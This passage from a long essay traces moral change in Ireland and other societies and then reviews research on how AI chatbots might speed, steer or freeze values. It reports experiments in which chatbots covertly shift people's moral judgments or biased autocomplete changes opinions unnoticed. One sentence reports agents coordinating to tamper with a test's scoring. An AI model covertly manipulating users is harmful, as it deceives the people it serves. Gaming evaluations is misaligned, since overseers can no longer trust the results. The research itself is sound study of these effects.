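Private opinion in Ireland therefore changed gradually over about fifty years, while public conduct and law changed in jumps. This resembles the threshold models, except that politicians, not voters, waited for others to change first. Voters did not need to wait for their neighbours because a referendum is a secret ballot.

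### Quebec, Spain and Poland

The Catholic Church also had a monopoly in Quebec, and lost it a generation earlier than in Ireland. During the "Quiet Revolution" of the 1960s, the provincial government took over schools, hospitals and welfare from the Church. Weekly Mass attendance among Catholics fell from over 80% in the late 1950s to about 40% by the mid-1970s, and births per woman fell from almost four to about two in a decade. Hardly any of the province's abuse scandals were public by then. The Irish Church lost its authority even though it kept most of the schools, so a state takeover can speed up the decline but isn't necessary for it.

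Spain's Church had been an ally of the dictator Francisco Franco. After he died in 1975, Spain legalised contraception in 1978, divorce in 1981 and same-sex marriage in 2005, ten years before Ireland. Spain began to confront clerical abuse at a national level only around 2018. Quebec and Spain show that a Catholic society can abandon the Church's sexual code without abuse scandals prompting it to do so.

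Poland is the hardest case to explain if prosperity, television or European integration caused the change in Ireland. It has grown much richer since 1989, joined the European Union in 2004 and sent large numbers of workers to Britain and Ireland. Yet it tightened its abortion law in 1993, and its constitutional court removed most of the remaining legal grounds for abortion in 2020. The communists had made abortion easily available, and the Church had supported the opposition to them. Restricting abortion could therefore feel like part of national liberation, much as Catholic laws did in 1920s Ireland.

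Young Poles have still left the Church quickly. The state polling centre CBOS found that the share of 18-to-24-year-olds who practised regularly fell from 69% in 1992 to 23% in 2021. Attendance among the young has therefore fallen in all these countries, but the law depends on national politics. Poland may also be at an earlier stage. Comparing four countries can show that a cause wasn't necessary, but it can't measure how much each cause contributed.

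### Imported, home-grown or Catholic

Conservative critics attribute the change to liberalism imported from abroad. Position Papers, a Catholic journal, writes that Ireland has "consciously chosen the individual over the social, and choice over tradition". The critics are partly right, since the language of equality and rights came largely from abroad, as did some of the money, and the European Court of Human Rights imposed one reform on an unwilling government.

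But the old code was imported too. The historian Emmet Larkin, whom Turpin and Willard quote, noted that the new devotions of the nineteenth century were "mainly of Roman origin". Irish people could also refuse the new values more easily than people in most societies could. They rejected divorce in 1986 and suffered no penalty. This looks like cross-fertilisation, in which local people such as Mary McGee and David Norris took up foreign ideas for their own reasons.

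The opposite reading, a revolution from within, rightly credits those dissidents, the women who wrote to newspapers, and the survivors who spoke about abuse. But it can reduce Catholicism to what they overthrew. Fahey describes a change inside Catholic ethics itself. He argues that before the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, the Church ranked faith (love of God) above charity (love of neighbour), so an offence against God counted for more than the suffering people caused one another. Afterwards, charity became a virtue equal to faith, and one that believers and unbelievers could share.

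His best evidence is how fast the clergy changed. James Kavanagh, a Dublin priest, wrote a manual of social ethics that was widely used in the 1950s. It presented good works as a way to spread the faith under the guidance of the popes. In 1971 he chaired the committee that organised a conference on poverty, and its programme mentioned neither conversion nor papal authority. A Church conference in 1970 had already repudiated the harsh treatment of unmarried mothers.

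Fahey is writing mainly about poverty. The bishops never applied this reasoning to contraception or abortion, but lay Catholics did. Kelsey Robbins, who spent more than a year with Catholics on both sides of the abortion debate, argues that many of those who voted for repeal were remaking their religion rather than rejecting it. The Catholics in Turpin's survey who believed in God but dismissed the Church's moral rules fit her description. The Catholics who still rated abortion as hardly ever justified in 2008 fit it too. If many of them later voted to allow abortion, they gave the rule against it less weight but still believed in it.

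Re-ranking best describes what practising Catholics did between about 1968 and the 1990s. It fits younger people less well. Most ex-Catholics in the survey did not believe in God, and people raised with little religion had no Catholic ranking to rearrange. For many of them, the rule against sex before marriage had disappeared.

### What the 2024 defeats show

The two amendments that voters rejected in 2024 help test these readings. Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) interviewed 3,557 people as they left polling stations. Of those who voted against recognising families not founded on marriage, about 4% said they wanted to protect the concept of the family. Complaints about vague wording and poor information were far more common. On the care amendment, 25% of No voters cited a lack of clarity and 6% the role of mothers or women. Another 8% feared that it would reduce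 the state's responsibility, an objection from people who wanted more public care.

Support by age also suggests that the No vote was not a revival of the old morality. Ipsos B&A's figures add up to 42% support for the family amendment among voters under 25 and 43% among those over 65. A revival should have produced a wide gap between these groups, like the one over abortion. However, the survey seriously understated the No vote on the amendment, at 57% when the true figure was 68%, probably because No voters were more likely to refuse an interview. Those who refused may have been more traditional than those who answered.

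The campaign also differed from those of 2015 and 2018. In *Post referendum reflections* (2024), Gallagher observes that many Yes advocates "virtually held their noses", and that the conviction and passion seemed to be on the No side. A citizens' assembly had recommended changes to these clauses, but the government altered the assembly's wording. Fewer than half of the voters in the survey knew that an assembly on gender equality had met.

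The defeats count against the view that Irish voters approve whatever is presented as progress. They count equally against the claim that an elite imposed liberal values on the country, because the government and all the large parties asked for a Yes in 2024 and lost by at least two to one.

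## Whether a change in values is an improvement

About two-thirds of Irish voters approved a constitutional ban on abortion in 1983, and about two-thirds voted to remove it in 2018. If approval made a change an improvement, both changes would be improvements. Each majority judged by the values it held at the time. Everyone who looks back on a moral revolution does the same, so people who grew up with the winning values will usually think the right side won.

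People approve of a practice more when they are used to it, so some of those who accept it today may do so mainly out of habit. *Anticipatory gaps challenge the public governance of heritable human genome editing* (Rueda, Segers and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which people objected less to human enhancement when they saw it as common. People also rejected in vitro fertilisation at first and later came to see it as normal.

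In *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, Evan Williams notes that the Romans called themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they went on crucifying people and keeping slaves.

### What would make a change progress

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer accepts a simple definition of moral progress as things becoming morally better or right acts becoming more common. Irish families, for example, once sent unmarried mothers to institutions, and hardly any would do so now. Most people today would call that an improvement, but philosophers disagree about what makes such changes improvements.

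Michele Moody-Adams thinks that people usually make progress by better understanding the values they already have, such as justice or compassion, and changing their conduct and institutions to match, rather than by discovering new values. Irish Catholics had always preached charity, and on this view they came to see that charity ruled out shutting a pregnant girl away. This partly solves the problem of hindsight, because a Catholic of 1930 could have followed the argument in her own terms. But it is hard to tell a deeper understanding of a value from a merely different one. The campaigners of 1983 could say that they were deepening respect for human life, and those of 2018 could say the same about respect for women. The account is also of little help when people drop a value altogether, as many young Irish people have dropped chastity.

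Philip Kitcher treats morality as a tool that people developed for living together. Early human groups needed rules because their members often failed to respond to one another's needs, and progress means solving such problems better. An observer can partly check for progress without settling what is ultimately good, for instance by finding out whether quarrels became rarer. But the old Irish code also solved problems, keeping inheritances clear and protecting families' standing with their neighbours, and it did so by sacrificing the interests of women whom nobody consulted. In later work, Kitcher therefore asks what everyone affected would accept in a well-informed conversation in which they took one another's needs seriously. By that test the mother and baby homes were wrong, but the test assumes that everyone's needs count, which a believer in strict hierarchy would deny.

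Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe several kinds of moral progress and give most attention to overcoming unwarranted exclusion. They argue that people tend to narrow their moral concern when they face disease, scarcity or hostile outsiders, and can widen it when they feel safe. A society that has become more inclusive can therefore become less so if conditions worsen. Unmarried mothers and their children are a plausible example of people who lived in a society without fully counting in it. Abortion is much harder for this account. Supporters of the 1983 amendment believed that they were including the unborn, and supporters of repeal believed that the law excluded women. Deciding which exclusion was unwarranted requires a further moral argument.

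Buchanan and Powell also hold that an improvement is moral progress only if people's moral capacities helped to bring it about. On this view, it would not be moral progress if a natural change in the environment wiped out a disease. Sauer calls this distinction largely artificial, because human cooperation lies behind almost every such gain. Even the chance that lightning will kill an American has fallen thirty-seven-fold since about 1900, partly because of better forecasting, medical treatment and electrical systems. In the United States, the stigma of illegitimacy faded largely as a by-product of contraception and divorce. This was moral progress on Sauer's wider definition, but it may have been only a welcome change on Buchanan and Powell's.

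### Whether moral history has a direction

Sauer goes further and argues that social change is biased towards improvement. In his account, the way each generation learns its norms from the last tends to favour better ones, and institutions preserve the gains, so they accumulate. He does not think that history has a final goal or that any particular society must get better, and he finds such a bias more plausible for humanity as a whole than for a single country.

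A weak bias toward improvement would be hard to detect. Suppose that each of eleven generations, spanning about three centuries, makes one moral change, that all the changes are equally important, and that each has a 55% chance of being an improvement. Improvements will outnumber declines in 63% of such histories, compared with 50% if there were no bias. One country's record over that period therefore can't show whether a bias exists. Even with a bias of this size, more than a third of countries would end up worse off.

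A sceptic can also object to how people choose the evidence. Sauer's uncontroversial examples include the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women, and the end of footbinding and duelling. They are uncontroversial because people now approve of them, and a list chosen that way would show improvement whatever had happened. Rini (2015) mentions a change that would probably not make the list. Temperance was a moral crusade in America a century ago, and hardly any trace of it remains today. Someone who thinks alcohol does great harm could call this a decline. A fairer test would select large moral changes before asking whether they were good.

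In *Agency in progress*, Bina (2023) points out that 2022 was one of the worst years for peace since the 1980s and that extreme poverty had recently worsened for the first time in 25 years. These figures measure living conditions, not values, but they count against Sauer because he insists on a definition of progress that covers both. Bina overstates the case by describing people who believe moral change has a direction as practically certain that regress will not happen. Sauer is one of those people, and he expects episodes of decline and reaction.

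Sauer replies to pessimists that moral standards rise faster than conduct, so people can feel that things are getting worse when they are improving. That is sometimes true, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because complaints can then count as signs of progress. He also thinks that asking "But is it progress?" about a new proposal unfairly biases people against it. Most proposals respond to real problems, he argues, and people can try them out and drop those that fail. But some changes do irreversible harm before anybody drops them.

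### Nazi medical ethics

In 1931 the German interior ministry issued guidelines, advanced for their time, that required consent for medical experiments. Two years later the new Nazi government passed a law under which special courts ordered the sterilisation of about 400,000 people said to have hereditary defects. From 1939 doctors selected disabled and mentally ill patients for killing, and by August 1941 the programme had gassed about 70,000 of them.

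Medical teaching changed as well. Students had to attend lectures on ethics, and a 1942 textbook by the physician Rudolf Ramm put a doctor's duty to the German people above the duty to the individual patient. Robert Baker counts this change in priorities as a moral revolution. Its supporters could have called it a deeper understanding of healing, with the nation as the patient, or a solution to the cost of long-term care. Buchanan and Powell's account gives the most direct reason to condemn it, which is that it stripped a group of people of moral standing. It also fails Kitcher's later test, because the patients had no say.

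If Germany had won the war, doctors trained on Ramm's textbook would probably have looked back on the change as progress. The change was short-lived because foreign armies ended it, so it is poor evidence that bad moral revolutions tend to fail by themselves.

The moral revolution behind the Nazi "euthanasia" programme can be criticised on grounds that do not depend on who won. Its supporters relied on false beliefs about heredity, and officials hid the killings by sending relatives death certificates with invented causes. Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the programme from the pulpit in August 1941, and Hitler halted the gassings later that month, although staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. The secrecy suggests the organisers did not expect the public to agree with them, so the revolution had probably gone further in the medical profession than in German society.

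### Outlooks that nobody can return to

Bernard Williams doubted that it always makes sense to judge the outlooks of the past. He called a confrontation between two outlooks "real" if both are live options for some group of people. An outlook is a live option for people who already hold it, or who could adopt it and live by it in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves. If one of the outlooks is not a live option for anyone, the confrontation is only "notional".

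Nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, because the society in which that life made sense no longer exists. In Williams's view, we can still describe the samurai's outlook and see how it differs from ours, but there is no point in praising or condemning it, since we can't adopt it or reject it. People in a traditional society may still be able to take up modern life, even though modern people can't take up theirs.

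The old Irish code is not distant in this way. Some Irish Catholics still live by it, and many people who passed through the institutions are alive, so it makes sense to ask whether the code was wrong and who was to blame. The Nazi outlook is not distant either, because people can still be drawn to its ideas about race and disability.

Distance matters less, too, where people at the time objected. Enslaved Romans did not need modern ideas to want their freedom, so a person who condemns Roman slavery now shares an objection that people already had then. Williams himself allowed that judgements about justice might apply further into the past than other moral judgements. The fact that an outlook is no longer a live option does not count against it either, since somebody may have destroyed it. The Crow could not go back to the warrior's life once they were on the reservation, but we can still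 blame the government that put them there.

If Williams is right about the most distant cases, claims of moral progress since the Bronze Age also lose much of their point. Comparisons across a lifetime or two are easier to defend.

### How people came to change their minds

Any judgment about whether a moral change turned out well relies on values that somebody disputes. An alternative is to judge how the change came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), the researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. She uses "legitimate" much as people do when they call a government legitimate, to describe how something arose, not how good it is. The main test she proposes is how far a person directs the change herself and could slow, stop or redirect it.

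Suppose that three women who oppose legal divorce all come to accept it.

- **Open argument.** One woman hears both sides at a public meeting, asks questions and talks to divorced friends. She changes her mind over several months and could have stopped listening at any time. Her change is legitimate. So, on the same test, is that of MacIntyre's convert, who freely learns a rival tradition from the inside.
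- **Coercion.** Another woman's employer dismisses anyone who opposes divorce. She pretends to agree and after some years believes what she says. Her change is illegitimate, though she at least knew that somebody was putting pressure on her.
- **Covert manipulation.** The third woman's news service secretly removes every argument against divorce and chooses stories that play on her fears. She feels no pressure and believes that she made up her own mind. Her change is illegitimate too, and harder to correct, because she can't resist something she doesn't know about.

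All three women end up with the same opinion, so the test cannot show whether divorce should be legal. People can arrive at a bad value through free reasoning or a good one under pressure. The test also gives little guidance about childhood. Nobody chooses their first values, and much moral change happens because new generations replace old ones. Ammann thinks her account still has to address parenting and education.

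Bina argues that a change is progress if it increases people's ability to decide for themselves (the outcome) or results from their using that ability better (the process). These conditions can conflict, as in the 1983 referendum, a free vote that entrenched a limit on what pregnant women could decide. The theory also favours autonomy from the start, so a person who puts obedience to God first has little reason to accept it.

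### Acting before the next revolution

Since moral revolutions have happened before, more will probably come, and later generations may condemn things that seem harmless now. In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Hopster set out eight possible responses to this prospect, some about what we should do and others about what we should believe, without endorsing any of them. Which response makes sense depends partly on how certain we are about the future. If we knew that a particular change was coming and would be an improvement, we would have a strong reason to act on it now, but if we expect only that values will change in some way, we have a reason to keep our options open.

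In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky reports a common objection to caring what future people will think of us, which is that they will simply have different views. The objection is sound if nothing has happened except the passage of time. Later opinions deserve extra weight only if the people who hold them have learned something, for example about what animals feel. Rueda and colleagues also do not assume that future generations will be right.

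We can have reason to prepare to correct our values without knowing which of them are mistaken. Evan Williams argues that a society can go seriously wrong in so many ways that it has probably gone wrong in at least one. If there were 20 independent ways to go wrong, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one serious mistake would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The numbers are only illustrative, and real mistakes are not independent, since a society that makes one may be more likely to make others like it. Williams concludes that looking for our moral mistakes is urgent, and that a society should save resources and stay flexible so it can correct them quickly.

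Rueda and colleagues apply similar reasoning to editing genes that children will inherit. They recommend that governments review their rules regularly and use sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. This prevents a temporary ban from becoming permanent just because nobody repeals it.

Constitutions differ in the same way. In *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism* (Vilaça and Karasinski, 2023), Danaher says that Ireland is more open to changes in values than the United States because a simple majority of Irish voters can approve an amendment. The American constitution requires much larger majorities, and its most recent amendment took effect in 1992, more than 200 years after Congress proposed it. But a constitution that is easy to amend makes it easier to make mistakes as well as to correct them. Irish voters added a restriction on abortion to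 their constitution in 1983 and removed it in 2018, and whichever decision was the mistake, it needed only a simple majority.

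## How AI could speed up, steer or freeze changes in values

AI could speed up or slow down changes in a society's values without anyone having decided that it should. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write new text. ChatGPT alone has an estimated 900 million weekly users, and many people now ask chatbots for personal advice. Chatbots might persuade people one at a time, or spread one outlook across many cultures. AI programs that act on people's behalf might develop customs of their own, and AI might change work and care so much that moral expectations change too. Researchers have measured some of these effects in the laboratory, but nearly all claims about whole societies are still forecasts.

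### Five minutes with a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Each participant rated eight mildly immoral acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant spoke for five minutes with a chatbot, which replied in text.

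For four of the acts, the researchers instructed the chatbot to shift the participant's rating without revealing this aim. It argued for a more lenient view if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter one if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them did so once more 14 to 16 days later.

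| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

These effects are large by the usual measure, Cohen's d, which compares a change with the spread of people's answers. Cohen's d ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 right after the conversation. For the follow-up, the paper's abstract gives the largest value as 2.07, but its results give 2.27. People moved by half a point to one and a half points on a nine-point scale.

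Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly. People who give an extreme rating one day tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which could be mistaken for persuasion because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. To check for this, the researchers looked at acts that participants had rated above 5 before a neutral chat. Those ratings held steady during the session, so the immediate effect looks real, but they fell over the next two weeks. Some of the leniency at the follow-up would therefore probably have appeared without any persuasion.

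The neutral chats didn't discuss the act, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoer hardly changed. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion, but the evidence is rather indirect. Excusing one manager also doesn't mean re-ranking one's values, since a person can go easier on him and still put fairness above family loyalty.

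*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), by Lyu, Kim and colleagues at Cambridge and Queensland, is the nearest thing to a replication. The researchers built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people answered 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and answered alone again two weeks after that. In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other half it would not. The researchers compared each person's answers to the two kinds of dilemma to estimate separately how strongly the person objected to doing harm and how much weight they gave to results.

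Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for. Both groups spent the same time on the same dilemmas, so extra thought alone can't explain why they moved apart. After two weeks, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on rules and from 0.98 to 0.73 on results. This partial fading makes the effect more believable than if it had grown by itself.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group that used no chatbot. Everyone then considered eleven proposed policies, including freer abortion, tighter gun laws, compulsory vaccination and harsher interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's objection to doing harm, which made them less willing to vote for each of the eleven. They found no such effect for the other chatbot. The estimate depends on a statistical model of how one attitude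 leads to another, and people answered straight after the conversation. The policies don't all belong to one political side, but each would change the law, so a popular chatbot that reasoned from rules might slow moral reform even if it never mentioned politics.

Other results differ on which arguments work. In a doctoral dissertation at Regensburg, Wolff found that rule-based advice reliably shifted people's choices in life-and-death dilemmas, but advice based on consequences had little effect. Advice from AI had about the same influence as advice from humans.

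Nobody has yet followed participants long enough to show a lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in adults' opinions are temporary, so a shift that lasts two weeks may still fade.

### Advice without reasons

According to the argument theory of Strimling and his colleagues, opinion drifts towards the side whose arguments appeal to more people. Experiments on AI advice suggest that arguments sometimes matter less than the theory implies. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas between helping themselves and helping others. Participants said they trusted human advisers more, but they followed the same advice just as readily when they thought it came from AI. In a second study, a chatbot that had just given poor, off-topic advice was no less persuasive afterwards. In a third, a chatbot's recommendations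 were no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made them less persuasive.

*Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that users accepted a chatbot's advice no more readily when it gave reasons. The same was true when participants believed the moral adviser was human, so the result probably reflects how people respond to advice in general rather than how they respond to machines.

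If people mostly defer to an AI adviser, the direction of moral change will depend less on which side has the better case and more on who sets up the adviser. That conclusion may not extend far beyond these experiments, because few people have a settled view on an invented dilemma. A Catholic who has argued with her sisters about divorce for twenty years does have a settled view on divorce, and she may want reasons before she changes it.

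AI can also influence people without giving them advice. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had 2,582 people write about public questions while a biased AI program offered to complete their sentences. Both their texts and the opinions they gave afterwards moved towards the AI's position, and most did not realise that the suggestions were biased. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported on the version published in March 2026. Teng and colleagues add that warning people about the bias beforehand did not protect them. By Ammann's test, this is an illegitimate way to change somebody's values.

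### One adviser for many cultures

*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a 2021 test in which an international group of researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. At the time, OpenAI had done little to control the model's answers, and about 93% of its training text was in English.

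One text was a 1996 Australian firearms law that makes owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3's summary put ownership above safety, with a warning that the law would lead to confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense", and a call for Australians to contact their representatives. In other summaries, Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism became dating advice about what women are naturally like, and Angela Merkel's appeal on behalf of refugees became a case for controlling immigration.

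The values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO changed less. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language negotiated by many governments is harder to distort. That would be a practical benefit of the kind of bargaining that Chang, Malik and Mehta went through. But such documents are also widely quoted in English, so they may have appeared more often in the model's training data.

These tests were exploratory and are now dated. The researchers chose texts that conflicted with majority American values, ran each English text only six times, and counted a single odd summary as informative. OpenAI kept altering the model while they worked, and nobody can repeat the tests. The results show that a model could reverse a ranking while appearing only to summarise it, but not how often this happened.

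Companies now train their models on people's ratings of answers as well as on text. Johnson and colleagues argue that it therefore matters who does the rating. In one early OpenAI project, 74% of the raters were American citizens. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared five OpenAI models with national surveys and found that all five gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as somebody from a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries, so users have some control if they know to ask. The newest model tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the finding may not hold for current models.

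AI writing suggestions can make people's writing styles more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about culturally specific subjects with or without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. This is evidence about expression rather than values, since a person can describe a festival in an American style and value it as much as before. But the autocomplete experiment suggests that people's opinions can shift to match what they write.

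Whether this is colonisation or exchange depends on whether people can refuse the values, alter them and recognise them as foreign. An individual can usually refuse a suggestion or use a different chatbot. Teng and colleagues used Doubao, a Chinese system with over 150 million weekly users. Refusing is harder for an employee whose office has adopted one assistant, or for speakers of a language in which only one works well. Users can also alter the values they adopt. People who borrow a foreign value normally know it is foreign, but readers of a slanted summary may believe they are reading their own country's law.

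AI models can also take on values from their users, because companies retrain models on what users write. In human exchanges, this kind of mutual influence was a sign of the fuller, two-way form of cross-fertilisation. It is weaker evidence with AI, because users' new text may already reflect the model's earlier answers. Present AI has the unequal power that moral colonisation requires, but no study has yet shown that AI has led one society's values to displace another's.

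### Conventions among AI agents

People have begun to hand tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out several steps with little supervision. When agents deal mainly with one another, they may settle on customs that no person chose. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a version of the naming game that Centola's team had run with human players.

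Most runs used 24 agents, all copies of one language model. At each meeting, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's instructions included its last five meetings but never mentioned a wider group. Even so, with three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter after about 15 rounds of the whole group, each made up of many meetings.

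The groups also favoured certain letters, even when single agents had no preference. In a game with only the letters Q and M, an agent with no history chose M 51% of the time, but by its third meeting it chose M 56% of the time. This happened because the model's reaction to failure was slightly asymmetric. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. One that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q in only 45%. Small differences like this added up until M usually won, a bias that testing one agent's first choice would not have revealed.

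Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use, so a minority was not always enough. Some groups gave up their weaker letter without any committed agents.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models. It could estimate a tipping point for seven of them, all outside the human range of 21% to 25%. A minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention in two models, and five needed 30% or more. In two others, no minority of any size tested could overturn it. When every agent saw the names in the same order, agents running on several of the models all picked the first name from the start. Copies of one model can therefore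 agree without having influenced one another.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the naming game rewards models for choosing the same name. The experiments therefore show that language models can sustain a norm when they are rewarded for it, but not which norms they would form without a reward. A convention could have turned out differently, but in very large groups the same name wins every time, so the result looks more like a fixed property of the model than a convention.

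Real agents do not meet at random either. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of up to 100,000 agents, with choice patterns taken from four models. In the most unequal network, most agents had a few contacts while a few had up to a hundred. The median share of committed agents needed to tip this network was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. Passaro and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and coordinated to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. Large groups of agents can evidently organise themselves outside simulations, though this was a joint project rather than a lasting custom.

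The step from letters to human values is still speculation. Suppose families let agents arrange who will look after an elderly parent, and the agents come to choose the nearest daughter by default. Each family could object, but many would accept the choice, and a norm about family duty would spread without anyone arguing for it. People might notice this moral drift only when a son offered to help and found that the arrangements already relied on his sister.

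### Doctors, patients and their agents

Technology has often changed values by changing what people can do for one another. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) use Danaher and Sætra's three domains to forecast how AI agents might do this in medicine. They cite an imagined case in which a woman with pelvic pain relies on a network of agents. One assesses her symptoms, some deal with scans and surgery, and others handle appointments and her insurer.

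If such a network diagnosed illness better than doctors, people might come to consider doctors negligent if they didn't consult it. The woman could get advice at any hour but might have to share data from her phone and other devices, so health would take priority over privacy more often than it does now.

Relationships would also change. Her doctor might become the person who explains and vouches for what the agents recommend. Chatbots tend to sound confident and agree with the user, and patients used to this may think less of a doctor who says "I don't know", an admission many people now regard as honest.

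The third domain is perception. In some studies, people have rated chatbots' replies as more empathic than physicians'. If patients start to prefer chatbots, "empathy" could come to mean a way of speaking rather than one person's concern for another. This would be a reinterpretation of the kind Hopster describes, since everyone would still value empathy.

Researchers have measured a few of the factors that could drive these moral changes, including the empathy ratings and some loss of skill among doctors who work with AI. The changes themselves are forecasts, which Ranisch and Salloch present as informed speculation. The forecast about negligence seems the most likely, because what people expect of doctors has usually risen with what doctors can do. The opposite of the forecast about empathy could happen. If simulated concern becomes free and constant, patients may value a busy person's attention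 more. Countries may also reach different answers, as Japan and the United States did about brain death even though their hospitals had the same ventilators.

Ranisch and Salloch suggest judging such changes by the purpose of medicine. If trust, confidentiality and shared decisions matter because they help people to heal, then a new arrangement that heals people equally well may be acceptable. This is a useful starting point, but it treats confidentiality only as a means to healing. A patient may put privacy first and want her history kept private even if her health suffers somewhat, and the purpose of medicine doesn't show that she is wrong.

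### Why values might change faster

AI makes arguments easy to produce. In Strimling's model, the pace of change is proportional to the chance of hearing an argument. If chatbots doubled that chance and changed nothing else, opinion would move twice as fast in the direction it was already going.

For opinions to change, people have to hear arguments they don't already accept. A chatbot that tells each user she is right would stop opinions from changing, just as conversation among people who already agree does.

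AI also brings cultures into closer contact. A villager can ask a chatbot to explain a foreign idea in local terms, which once depended on the activists and lawyers Merry described. But people will borrow little from another culture if the chatbot replaces its values with American ones, as GPT-3 sometimes did in its summaries.

Finally, AI could change the material conditions of life quickly. The plough shaped ideas about women over many centuries, whereas the pill changed some women's behaviour within a few years. If AI takes over much paid work, people may soon have to decide whether a person without a job deserves less respect. On Inglehart's theory, however, most adults would keep the values they grew up with, so the main change in values would come a generation later, even if material conditions changed quickly.

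### How values might freeze

The opposite worry is value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to change. AI could contribute to this partly because models learn from text people have already written. A chatbot built in Ireland in 1977 from the previous fifty years of newspapers, sermons and laws would have learned mostly from text that condemned contraception or avoided the subject, although most people surveyed that year no longer thought it always wrong. Its answers would have reflected what people said in public, making the private majority look even smaller than it already seemed.

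But old text may cause only a delay, since companies can retrain a model on newer writing. People might also have confided their doubts to the chatbot, and anyone who read those conversations would have learned early that the doubters were a majority.

Retraining brings its own danger, which Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI adviser try to estimate an unknown number. Each user gathers a little evidence every round and combines it with the adviser's latest estimate:

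new estimate = (own confidence × own estimate + trust × adviser's confidence × adviser's estimate) ÷ (own confidence + trust × adviser's confidence)

The denominator of this fraction becomes the user's new confidence. The adviser then updates from the users' estimates in the same way. Each user treats the adviser as an independent source, although the adviser's estimate already includes her own. So she counts her own opinion twice, and the adviser passes the result on to everyone else.

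Suppose there are 100 users, and that by bad luck their early evidence pointed the wrong way. If the adviser gives each user's confidence a weight of 0.05, and users give the adviser's confidence the same weight, then one unit of misplaced confidence among the users comes back to each of them as 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 units. After another cycle it is about 0.06, and the echo dies away as real evidence accumulates. If both weights are 0.2, one unit comes back as 4, then 16, then 64. New evidence adds only a steady amount each round, so it soon makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues prove that the users never settle on the truth if

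(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the adviser's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the adviser. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough.

This is less alarming than it sounds for an adviser with hundreds of millions of users, because λ₁ would not stay the same as the number of users grew. If the adviser counted all its users together as a single voice, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also leaves out friends, newspapers and anybody who checks the facts independently. It concerns a question with a true answer, whereas a moral question may not have one, so only the growth of unjustified confidence carries over.

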